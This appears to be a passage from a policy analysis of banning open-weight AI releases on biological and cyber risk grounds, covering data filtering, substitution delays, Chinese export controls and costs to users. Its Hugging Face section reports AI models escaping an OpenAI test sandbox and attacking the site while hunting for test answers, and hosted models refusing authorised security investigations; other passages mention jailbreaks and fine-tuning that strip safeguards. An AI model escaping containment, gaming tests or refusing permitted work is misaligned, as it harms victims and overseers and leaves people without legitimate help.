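None of these experiments used a model as large as the leading open-weight ones. The first stage of training Reflection's Beam took roughly 145 times as many operations as training a *Deep Ignorance* model, and about 1,100 times as many as the largest GRAM model. REX comes closest because it starts from models that other developers had already trained at great expense. But one of those models, Qwen3.5, uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights at a time, while Beam uses 23.4 billion.

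The difference in capability matters as much as the difference in size. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it reached about 50% on the standard WMDP-Bio questions, so filtering had little dangerous knowledge to keep out. They did not train the model to hold a conversation or use tools, and it was weaker than other open-weight models of its size. Their result is good evidence that filtering can keep facts out of a modest model, but much weaker evidence about a model that can plan an experiment.

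Scale could also make filtering harder. A filter that misses one hazardous document in a hundred will let far more through when the training data is 24 trillion tokens rather than 550 billion. But GRAM's results give some reason for optimism, because removal kept pace with filtering as the models grew to 5 billion weights.

Some developers may already filter data at full scale. By August 2025, several frontier developers had mentioned doing so, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked that it worked. Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether the filtering's effects would survive retraining.

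### What the user can supply, and what the model can work out

Even perfect filtering of the training data controls only what a model has learned, so a user can still supply the missing information by pasting in a scientific paper. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. When they included the relevant summary with each question, both the filtered and unfiltered models performed well. Adding circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use the supplied text, but no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the text.

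They argue that a model adds little in such cases, because anyone who can find a document can also read it. The study of novices working at computers gives this some support, since models made no clear difference on the virology task for which everyone received the key paper.

However, copying an answer from a summary is the easiest way to use a document. A novice with ten technical papers may not understand any of them, but a strong model could explain the terms, identify where two papers disagree and adapt a procedure to the novice's equipment. This requires general scientific ability, which filtering is supposed to leave intact.

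A capable model might also work out information that its developer filtered from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts found in only a few documents. A model can't easily deduce the result of an experiment it has never read about, but it might well deduce why a cell culture keeps dying, because the answer follows from ordinary cell biology. Anthropic accepts that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

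The experiments do not settle how far this kind of reasoning could go. They mostly test whether a model can recall facts or predict text, and the models tested are too weak to show what a leading model could infer. A model with search tools might not need to infer much, since it could look for the missing papers.

### Could the tutor do without the hazardous part?

Suppose the company with the biotechnology tutor wants to publish a safer version, so it filters out only the narrow set of topics that BioTIER rates as most relevant to a catastrophe. A student of plant genetics or industrial fermentation would probably notice no difference, and neither would most undergraduates if the filter was precise.

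The doctoral student whose virus won't grow in her cell cultures is harder to protect. Broad filtering by the company makes the model less useful to her as a tutor, while narrow filtering leaves the help she needs available to an attacker with the same problem.

Much of the tutor's possible danger also comes from ordinary coursework rather than forbidden facts. DNA assembly, which many novices struggled with in the 2025 laboratory trial, is ordinary work for biotechnology students. A company could not remove it and still have a biotechnology tutor, but if it left the material in, an attacker could still get help with some of the steps he is most likely to fail.

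So the published tutor could be made somewhat less dangerous, mainly by leaving out specific knowledge about dangerous pathogens, and still keep most of its teaching value. An attacker would have to find that knowledge elsewhere or retrain the tutor on it. This might stop an impatient novice, but it would do much less to stop an organised group. If the group posted its retrained version, the novice could download it.

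The company could test whether the filtered tutor is safe enough to publish. In the earlier example, novices scored 20 points out of 100 with a search engine and 42 with the full tutor after a tester had fine-tuned it, which was just above the threshold for a ban. The tester could also fine-tune the filtered tutor and supply it with relevant papers. The comparison group should get those papers too, because an attacker without the tutor could also read them. If the group with the tutor then scored 36 and the comparison group 24, the tutor would have raised scores by half, and a rule that bans models for doubling scores would let the company publish.

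## Whom would a ban keep from the capability, and for how long?

There is a lot of truth in the common objection that a ban would be futile because dangerous capabilities will spread anyway. A developer in another country can publish an equally capable model, and a state can steal one or train its own. But a ban could delay a lone attacker for much longer than it delays a state, because he depends on someone else putting a model online. How much longer depends mainly on whether the ban binds Chinese developers.

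### Other routes to the same capability

| Route | Who could use it | What a ban on publishing weights would change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights published in another country | Anyone | Nothing, unless that country has the same rule |
| Training a comparable model | States and large companies | Nothing, since building the model stays lawful |
| Distillation of a closed model | Developers who can collect a great many of its answers | Little, since the closed model stays online |
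| Theft of weights | States, and perhaps skilled criminal groups | It keeps the weights worth stealing |
| Misuse of a hosted service | Anyone who can get past the host's safeguards | Nothing directly, though the host can improve its safeguards |

Foreign releases matter most because they give everyone the capability at once. Adler's *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (2025) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 model four months after OpenAI previewed it. Adler, who once led research on dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, expects a handful of developers to match any leading laboratory within months, because no laboratory relies heavily on secret techniques. These developers are large organisations, so a lone attacker would benefit from their training only if one of them published the resulting model.

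Developers can also build on weights that are already public, which a ban on new releases would not remove. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, without a new base model. By Z.ai's figures, the score on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into an attack, rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Z.ai has far more money and skill than an ordinary user, but another company could have started from GLM-5.2's published weights.

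Distillation may copy some abilities better than others. Kimi K3 fell far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks in the joint British and American tests. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation.

Misusing a hosted service takes much less skill, and few of the novices in the computer-based study seemed to have trouble with the safeguards. Hosts may have strengthened them since. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques that often got past GLM-5.3's refusals failed on Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers work for Anthropic and were comparing its product with a competitor's, so an independent test would be more convincing.

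### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from January 1 to May 28, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. The average gap in scores was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

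This method can count an open-weight model as having caught up when it is probably still a little worse. When Epoch required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Even six months may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and the index leaves out models that closed developers have not released.

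Open-weight models' lag behind closed models in cyber skills seems to have shrunk. In July, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind. The lag was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks.

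UK AISI also warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. GLM-5.3, released in August, repeated at least part of it. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). That suggests a lag of four or five months. But in October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on a broader cyber index (*Open-weight models*). Z.ai's own figures put the model slightly ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but well behind both at exploiting them, so the lag depends on which skill is measured.

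None of these estimates is for biology. UK AISI says its results can't support conclusions about other capabilities. The closest substitute is SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind on cyber and biology tasks together.

The lags above exist without a ban, because closed developers already choose not to publish their best models. A ban would lengthen the public's wait only if it stopped the developers who are now catching up.

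If an American company wanted to publish a model well ahead of every open-weight one, an American ban might keep that capability from the public for four to seven months, until a foreign developer caught up. If the model only equalled one that people could already download from China, the ban would delay nobody. Reflection's Beam would have been an example, at least on the pathogen test, where it barely beat GLM-5.2.

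### Who would have to wait

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey turns the futility objection into a calculation. He assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute for a withheld model at some constant rate, r, by whichever route comes first. The chance that a group has a substitute by year t is then 1 − exp(−rt). Publishing the model raises that chance to 1, so what publication adds is:

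added capability by year t = usefulness of the model to the group × exp(−rt)

Setting the usefulness to 1 for everyone gives these results:

| Group | Assumed rate per year | Average wait for a substitute | Added after one year | Added after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Defenders who would otherwise lack access | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 | 0.12 |
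| Opportunistic attackers with no substitute | About 0 | Indefinite | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

The 0.39 means sophisticated adversaries have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, so publication makes a difference to them only in the other 39% of cases. Withholding the model restricts defenders more than it restricts these adversaries. It restricts opportunistic attackers most, because they use whatever is freely available and don't look for substitutes.

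These rates are assumptions. Commey says nobody has measured how long adversaries and defenders need to find a substitute, or how many attackers would be enabled only by a public release.

Even accurate rates would not be enough to determine which policy is better, because the good or harm a unit of capability does can vary greatly depending on who has it. Suppose a unit prevents 10 deaths when defenders have it and causes 8 when sophisticated adversaries do. After one year, publication would prevent about 5 deaths through the defenders and cause about 3 through the adversaries. It would still save lives on balance if opportunistic attackers caused 1 more death, but it would cause more deaths than it prevented if they caused 3 more.

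The ranking of the groups by how much a model adds to their capability can also change. A model five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders could add more to the adversaries' capability even if adversaries found substitutes faster. In some fields, defenders might find substitutes faster because they can buy access openly.

A more serious problem is that the model treats each group's search for a substitute as independent. When a Chinese company uploads a strong AI model, every group gets a substitute on the same day, including the opportunistic attackers, whose rate of finding one is supposed to be near zero. The last row of the table therefore applies only if no one anywhere publishes an equivalent.

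### How fast is too fast?

The futility objection implies that withholding a model stops being worthwhile once adversaries can replace it quickly enough. Commey calculates the break-even point. Suppose that withholding the biotechnology tutor would prevent 100 units of harm by sophisticated adversaries if they could never find a substitute, and that publishing it would otherwise bring a net benefit of 50 units, after subtracting misuse by opportunistic attackers. Withholding and publishing are then equally good if sophisticated adversaries would still do half of the 100 units of harm with the tutor withheld.

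The threshold rate is:

r* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

Here θ is the share of the harm that would have to happen anyway for publication to be better, and ρ is the discount rate, which makes later harm count for less. With θ at 0.5 and the paper's discount rate of 0.35 a year, the threshold is also 0.35, which corresponds to an average wait of almost three years. Publication is better if adversaries would find a substitute sooner than that. If publication brought only 20 units of other benefits, θ would be 0.8 and the threshold would be 1.4, which corresponds to an average wait of about eight and a half months.

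If publishing a model let opportunistic attackers do enough damage to outweigh its benefits, withholding it would be better however quickly sophisticated adversaries could obtain a substitute. For biological weapons, whether this is so depends on how much a model would help novices, which is disputed. The speed at which a state could obtain something similar hardly matters if a published model would help an untrained person cause mass deaths, but it matters much more if novices would mostly fail in the laboratory anyway.

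Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of 13 assumptions: hosting only, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, publication with removable safeguards, and publication with minimal restrictions. Publication with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of the combinations, early access in 31.3%, hosting only in 18.3%, and publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

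These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't probabilities. Hosting only was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. The assumption about opportunistic misuse made a particularly large difference. Hosting only was best in 2.5% of combinations when that misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% when it was in the highest. The adversaries' speed in finding substitutes, on which the futility objection rests, had a smaller effect. Hosting only was best in 25.3% of combinations when that speed was in the slowest quarter of its range and 12.9% when it was in the fastest.

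Early access works only if defenders finish preparing before adversaries find a substitute or the weights become public. At the paper's assumed rates, defenders need just under five months on average, and a one-year head start would succeed about 70% of the time.

Anthropic tried to create such a head start in April by giving Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived. But users aren't protected from a flaw until they install the fix, and a published fix can show attackers where to look. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

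Biological defences are likely to take longer to develop than software updates. A few months' delay could help if a vaccine or a new system for checking DNA orders was nearly ready, but it would be too short to develop one from scratch.

### Does the hardware keep attackers out?

The largest open-weight models need hardware that few people own. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum memory for GLM-5.3 at 217 GB, which would fill almost three 80 GB chips. The larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models can run on one such chip. So a small hospital or a lone attacker may be able to download a model but not run it.

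However, users can pay someone else to run the model. UK AISI used outside hosts for the open-weight models it tested. It estimated that a long simulated attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Other hosts may charge more or less, but prices like these would deter few people.

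A third-party host can monitor its customers and refuse them, just as a closed developer can. But a customer refused by one host can try another, perhaps in a different country, and a group with its own altered version of a model can rent chips to run it. Payments and accounts may leave evidence for investigators. The hardware requirement is therefore a bigger obstacle for someone who needs complete secrecy than for someone willing to rent.

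The hardware needed to match a given model's performance also shrinks with time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year. That finding concerns general performance, and a small model may not retain as much specialised knowledge of virology. If small models do retain it, a ban that relied on the size of today's models to limit misuse would need another safeguard within about a year.

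### What China says and does about open release

Chinese leaders promote open models but also want to control them. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi also called in that speech for AI to be secure and controllable, and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control.

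Earlier that month, officials had discussed limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). They reportedly wanted to protect national security and control valuable technology, aims that differ from the usual reasons for a capability-based restriction. A government with those aims might restrict a harmless model because foreign competitors wanted it.

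On October 16 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the controls would restrict exports of core technology, including weights, for models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion weights or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) adds a threshold of 10^26 training operations and describes the technical limits as separate grounds for control, so a model might be controlled even if it involves no important data. Kimi K3 exceeds the size limit given in both articles.

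This time the commerce ministry's spokesperson did cite misuse, saying that non-state actors could use the technology to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. But the thresholds are based on size and rank rather than dangerous abilities.

The draft would also exempt open-source technology that is already public and access through hosted services, and exports involving open-source AI could receive automatic licences. If those licences are easy to get, Chinese developers may go on publishing much as before. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks that Beijing is showing it can shut off the supply but is not actually doing so.

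The public had until November 15 to comment, but a registration requirement took effect immediately. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance while the government finishes the rules. The article also says the draft leaves some doubt about what counts as exporting an AI model.

Chinese developers have also shown some caution. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. It said its work with Chinese security teams had uncovered 2,436 vulnerabilities, 53 of them public at the time, in 269 open-source projects.

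Z.ai published the weights on August 28. At the rates assumed in Commey's model, a two-week head start would give defenders only about a 9% chance of finishing in time. Z.ai was willing to delay a release over a dangerous capability, but not for long enough to help defenders much. Fasano and colleagues also consider the safeguards on the released model lax.

### One country, its allies, or China as well

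An American ban would leave the best Chinese models online. In the data behind Epoch AI's May estimate, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, while gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published the previous August, scored 140.8. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. It argues that shutting down American open-weight development would not slow China and would push users around the world towards Chinese models.

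The download figures show that a substitute is easy to find. They are weaker evidence about a ban based on capability, because American companies could still publish any model below the threshold, and many users don't need more than that. The argument applies best to users who want the most capable model they can download. If the only downloadable models above the threshold came from China, those users would have to choose one of them.

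Commey's formula gives a rough estimate of what an American ban would achieve. Suppose the tutor is better than any open-weight model, and a Chinese equivalent would take six months to appear on average. Opportunistic attackers would then find a substitute at a rate of 2 a year instead of about 0. After one year, publication would have added only 0.14 to their expected capability instead of nearly 1. The ban would have delayed these attackers by about six months, and it would have delayed defenders who depended on downloadable models by just as long.

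Extending the rule to American allies would cover developers such as Mistral in France and stop companies from avoiding the rule by publishing from Paris or London. But it would not add much delay while the strongest open-weight models come from China, because attackers in allied countries could download those too.

A rule that included China would affect a lone attacker far more. If the average wait for another equivalent rose to five years, publishing the tutor would still add 0.82 to his capability after one year, so most of the benefit of withholding it would remain. The rule would do little about states, because the Chinese and American armies could still use their own countries' closed models.

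Adler argues that such an agreement is in both countries' interests, since neither can control what the other releases and both want to keep biological weapons away from terrorists. He points to past agreements banning chemical weapons. Amodei hopes for Chinese cooperation on biological testing for similar reasons. The October draft suggests that Beijing is prepared to regulate the export of weights, which an agreement would require. But its commerce ministry cited attacks on infrastructure and government systems as the reasons for the draft, and the thresholds would need to change.

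A ban on publication would be easier to verify than a ban on training, because anyone can see a public upload. The two governments would still have to agree on which models were above the threshold. They might also dispute who was responsible for an anonymous leak, since a developer could post its own weights and claim they had been stolen.

Even a ban that applied in every country would come after the release of GLM-5.3 and its predecessors. Everyone who had saved those models would still have them, and companies could train them further. If smaller models keep catching up with older frontier ones, more developers would be able to cross a fixed threshold each year, and governments would have to find and regulate all of them.

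## What would be lost if such models could not be released?

A ban with a high threshold would not affect most everyday uses of open-weight models, because tasks like writing code or answering customers don't require capabilities such as expert-level virology. It would mainly hurt people who need to run or modify the strongest models themselves, such as security teams and outside safety researchers. A low threshold would affect far more people, because it would stop the release of nearly every strong open-weight model.

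The July 2026 industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft and many other companies signed, argues that open weights lower costs, give customers control, keep markets competitive, and help with safety research and cyber defence. It opposes a general ban on open weights and never mentions biology or a capability threshold, so its arguments don't all apply equally to a narrower rule.

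### Cheaper models and wider access

Most organisations can't afford to train a leading model, so they have to use someone else's. The signatories argue that open weights let a startup or a university build on such a model without paying "frontier-model prices for every task".

American companies already do this, often with Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) investigated the practice for seven months and published their findings on November 20. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the food delivery company DoorDash has deployed several families of Chinese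 models. Anysphere built a model for its programming tool, Cursor, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Nobody knows how much American businesses rely on open weights overall. The committees cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different AI models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (eWeek, 2026) cites an estimate that the Chinese share of American companies' usage was below 10% a year earlier.

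The committees warn that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because a company that runs a model on its own machines leaves no record at OpenRouter. But neither does a company that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the open-weight share of all AI use could be much lower than 60%. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* notes, for example, that Airbnb told CNBC its AI work runs mainly on American models.

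Cost is a large part of the appeal. The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. The consultancy Sinolytics calculates a factor of 89 by comparing DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.28 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.8, at $25. But the two models are very different, and a weaker one may need more attempts to finish the same job. In UK AISI's long simulated cyberattack, GLM-5.2 cost a little over half as much as Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The committees did not estimate what companies pay to run models on their own hardware. They also note that leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and depend on state support, so today's prices may not last.

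Most of these savings don't depend on dangerous capabilities. The signatories themselves advise organisations to reserve the strongest models for "genuine frontier problems" and use "efficient, specialized models everywhere else". Airbnb's assistant can help a guest change a booking without any information on how to grow a virus. Cursor is a harder case because it needs to build on a strong general model, which may also contain a lot of biology knowledge.

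### Control over data and suppliers

The signatories also argue that open weights protect customers from dependence on a single provider. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility". Axios reports that Amodei accepts part of this argument, agreeing that open models can expand access, competition and customer control.

Some professionals can't send their data to a host. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) gives the examples of classified material and documents protected by legal privilege. A host's promise not to keep a client's files doesn't help a lawyer who isn't allowed to let them leave the firm's computers.

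A downloaded model also stays available, because nobody can recall published weights. This is the main reason for a ban, but it also makes the models dependable. When Anthropic took its best models offline in June, all its customers lost access to them. No developer could have cut off a hospital running a downloaded model on its own server.

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China worry about another kind of dependence, on Chinese models. New Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting access from abroad. Existing copies would still work, but a company that had built its products on Qwen or Kimi might have to choose between an ageing model and an expensive move to another one. Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of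 geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

An American ban could make such a move harder. The committees found that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance, and they recommend a national initiative to build one. If that initiative produced a model as strong as the leading closed ones, a ban above a capability threshold might prevent its release.

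### Competition and the concentration of power

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can host it and compete on price. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that restricting open models could raise the cost of AI, while the success of open models could turn AI into a commodity and reduce OpenAI's and Anthropic's profit margins.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. In a July post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he called them "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue". The companies do not explicitly ask for that in any of their main federal proposals, and Amodei denies that it is his goal, but a ban could reduce competition whatever its supporters intended.

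Under a ban, a new company could still sell access to its model, but it couldn't win customers by letting them download it, and other companies couldn't build on the weights without its permission. Open-weight models can easily reach customers who might never sign a contract with the developer. Bot Mutiny reports, for example, that Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer or maintained a commercial agreement with one.

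The concern about power covers access as well as prices. If a handful of companies host every model above the threshold, they and the governments that regulate them decide who may use the strongest AI, and for what. A badly designed filter could cut off a whole profession from these models at once. The signatories call such models "single points of failure" and note that outsiders may not be able to detect a failure inside one.

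Open weights are only a partial remedy, because the largest models need expensive hardware and a large company or a government can therefore do much more with them than a small business can. A ban could require developers to license their models to several competing hosts. That would preserve some price competition, but users would still need a host's approval to use the models.

### Safety research that needs the weights

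Outsiders usually study a hosted model by sending it questions and reading the answers. With the weights, they can also fine-tune the model, examine its internal processing and change parts of it. Jin and colleagues needed the weights to test their method for removing hazardous knowledge from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, and no university group could easily have trained comparable models. Researchers also need a model that stays the same, because nobody can repeat an earlier experiment if the host has changed the model without notice.

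The signatories compare this kind of scrutiny to open-source software, where many people can find and fix flaws. But a programmer can read source code and correct the faulty line, while inspecting a model's billions of weights doesn't show how it will behave. The committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss important differences in the behaviour of Chinese models. Uren finds this warning vague and thinks it applies to any AI system. DoorDash treats everything its models produce as untrusted, as a precaution.

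Fixes also spread differently for open-weight models than for open-source software. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the open-source publishing software Drupal, describes how Drupal's security team keeps a flaw private until it has a fix and then tells site owners to upgrade. Most owners have good reason to upgrade because the flaw endangers their own sites, but someone who wants a model's help with a dangerous virus has no reason to install a version that refuses.

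Amodei rejects the claim that open weights necessarily make AI safer, and research hasn't yet settled whether he is right. It does show that outsiders can do useful safety work with weights, and they can do much of it on models below any likely threshold. The *Deep Ignorance* models, for example, were small and not very capable. But nobody knows whether methods tested on such models would work on leading ones, and a ban would prevent outsiders from finding out unless developers gave them access. A developer could invite researchers to work with its weights on secure computers, but it would then be choosing its own critics unless the law gave that choice to someone else.

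### What happened at Hugging Face

The signatories argue that defenders need AI models comparable to the ones attackers use. Supporters of open weights can cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the model-hosting website, as a recent example.

AI models attacked Hugging Face after escaping from the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for this internal test, and it announced on July 21 that the incident had happened during a model evaluation (OpenAI, 2026). *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. The models were closed, so a ban on publishing weights would not have prevented the attack.

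Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible when it published its own account on July 16. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the following steps:

1. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion.
2. Its staff wanted AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried frontier models through commercial services.
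3. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. The safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker.
4. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers. With AI, they finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The attack data and the stolen credentials never left the company.

Hugging Face's later technical report identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. According to Forlini, the report says they "refused a large part of that work", which suggests they did some of it. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage crediting open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, with helping to decipher most of the attacker's encrypted code.

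The usual story is therefore true, but some versions overstate it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) wrote that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to detect the breach as well as respond to it. In its own account, the company credits GLM-5.2 only with the analysis and does not name the models behind its alerts. A better model might not have helped during the attack anyway. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the main failure was that the company's systems did not connect the alerts or give them a high enough priority at the time.

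Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an attack, but it also wrote that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". If the company had arranged an approved account with fewer refusals in advance, that might have solved the problem of refusals, but it would still have had to send the stolen credentials to an outside host.

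Other security workers face the same obstacle. Mishcon de Reya reports that commercial providers regularly refuse authorised security testing, even when the tester has a contract and written permission. Sacks claimed that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. His post is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with these accounts.

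If a ban aimed only at biology had bound Z.ai, Hugging Face could still have lost GLM-5.2 as a security tool. The model may already be over a lower biological threshold, and the same weights contain its knowledge of viruses and its ability to analyse malicious code.

Attackers use open-weight models too. Several large South Korean financial institutions suffered breaches in late September and early October. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

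### Does the defence argument carry over to biology?

Amodei doubts that open weights will favour defenders, and biology is his main example. In Anthropic's July post, he worries that sufficiently capable models could help people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials. He writes that defence would be a "multi-year operational task in the best case", citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccine development.

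In software security, attackers and defenders do much of the same work, since both look for flaws. A defender who finds one first can write a fix and copy it to millions of computers at almost no cost. Defenders can still lose, because users install fixes late and an attacker needs only one flaw that everyone else has missed. But a stronger model can speed up most of the defender's work, and a head start of a few weeks can be valuable.

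Vaccines take much longer to reach people than software fixes do. A model might help scientists design a vaccine in days, but they would still have to test it on people, and manufacturers would have to produce enough doses. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That is faster than Amodei's "multi-year" suggests, although vaccinating much of the world took far longer. Meanwhile, a virus keeps spreading. If infections doubled every week, 100 cases would become more than 100,000 in ten weeks.

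Someone making a virus also faces more obstacles than a hacker, who can do everything from a keyboard. The virus maker has to succeed in a laboratory, where almost all the novices in the 2025 trial fell short even with AI models. Amodei's fear depends on future models helping many more people overcome those obstacles. The founder of Drupal wrote that, as of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that made catastrophic harm much easier, but he thought one would eventually appear.

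The software analogy works better for defences that people can prepare before an outbreak, such as screening DNA orders or cleaning indoor air. AI could help improve both, and the improvements would work against many viruses. But most specialists who develop these defences work for DNA suppliers, health agencies, universities or manufacturers, and a host could check who they are. In software, almost every organisation with a server has to defend itself, so vetting all the defenders would be much harder.

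For this reason, the defence argument for publishing weights is weaker in biology than in software. In biology, it is strongest for laboratories in countries that an American host refuses to serve or cannot reliably vet. An outbreak could easily start in one of those countries, and everyone else would benefit if scientists there had good tools.

Amodei wants pre-release testing to determine whether a model helps attackers or defenders more. Tests can measure how much a model helps novices with laboratory work, but it is much harder to measure how many months the model would save in producing a vaccine. A regulator could therefore end up with good evidence of a model's dangers but only guesses about its benefits.

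### What any ban would cost, and what only a low threshold would

If a ban worked, outsiders could not study or alter the most capable models without the developer's permission. They also could not keep their own copies, so they would lose access if the host withdrew a model. If the threshold were high, few people would feel these losses at first, because the models they use every day would remain available.

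A low threshold would affect ordinary businesses as well. A cutoff at the median expert's score on the pathogen test, for example, would have stopped the publication of all 13 open-weight models that Reflection tested. Companies could keep running the copies they already had, but they would have no successors to move to, and their tools would gradually fall behind.

General models tend to learn more biology as they improve, so even a threshold that only one or two models reach today could block the release of most good general-purpose models in a few years. Lawmakers could raise the threshold to allow their release, but a given level of help with viruses does not become less dangerous because more models can provide it. Releasing these models safely would require better defences or a reliable way to remove the dangerous knowledge.

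*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) proposes controlling specific dangerous capabilities rather than whole models. Under one version, a developer would publish the core weights and restrict access to the most sensitive components. De Gregorio admits this would be technically challenging. GRAM's removable modules could make this separation possible for biology, but nobody has tested them on a leading model.

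Supporters of open weights also disagree about when a government should step in. The industry letter's signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That is reasonable for a danger such as fraud, where the government can learn from early cases and tighten the rules, but for an engineered pandemic it could mean waiting to act until one has happened.

The founder of Drupal would allow a government to block a release earlier if it had clear evidence that releasing the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger rather than send users to another country's model. Much less would be lost under a ban that met both conditions than under one based on test scores alone, because it would not block any model with an equally dangerous substitute already online.

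### Who could manage with a substitute

Smaller models and hosted services would preserve many of these benefits, but not for everyone:

| User | A smaller open-weight model | Hosted or vetted access | What the user would still lose |
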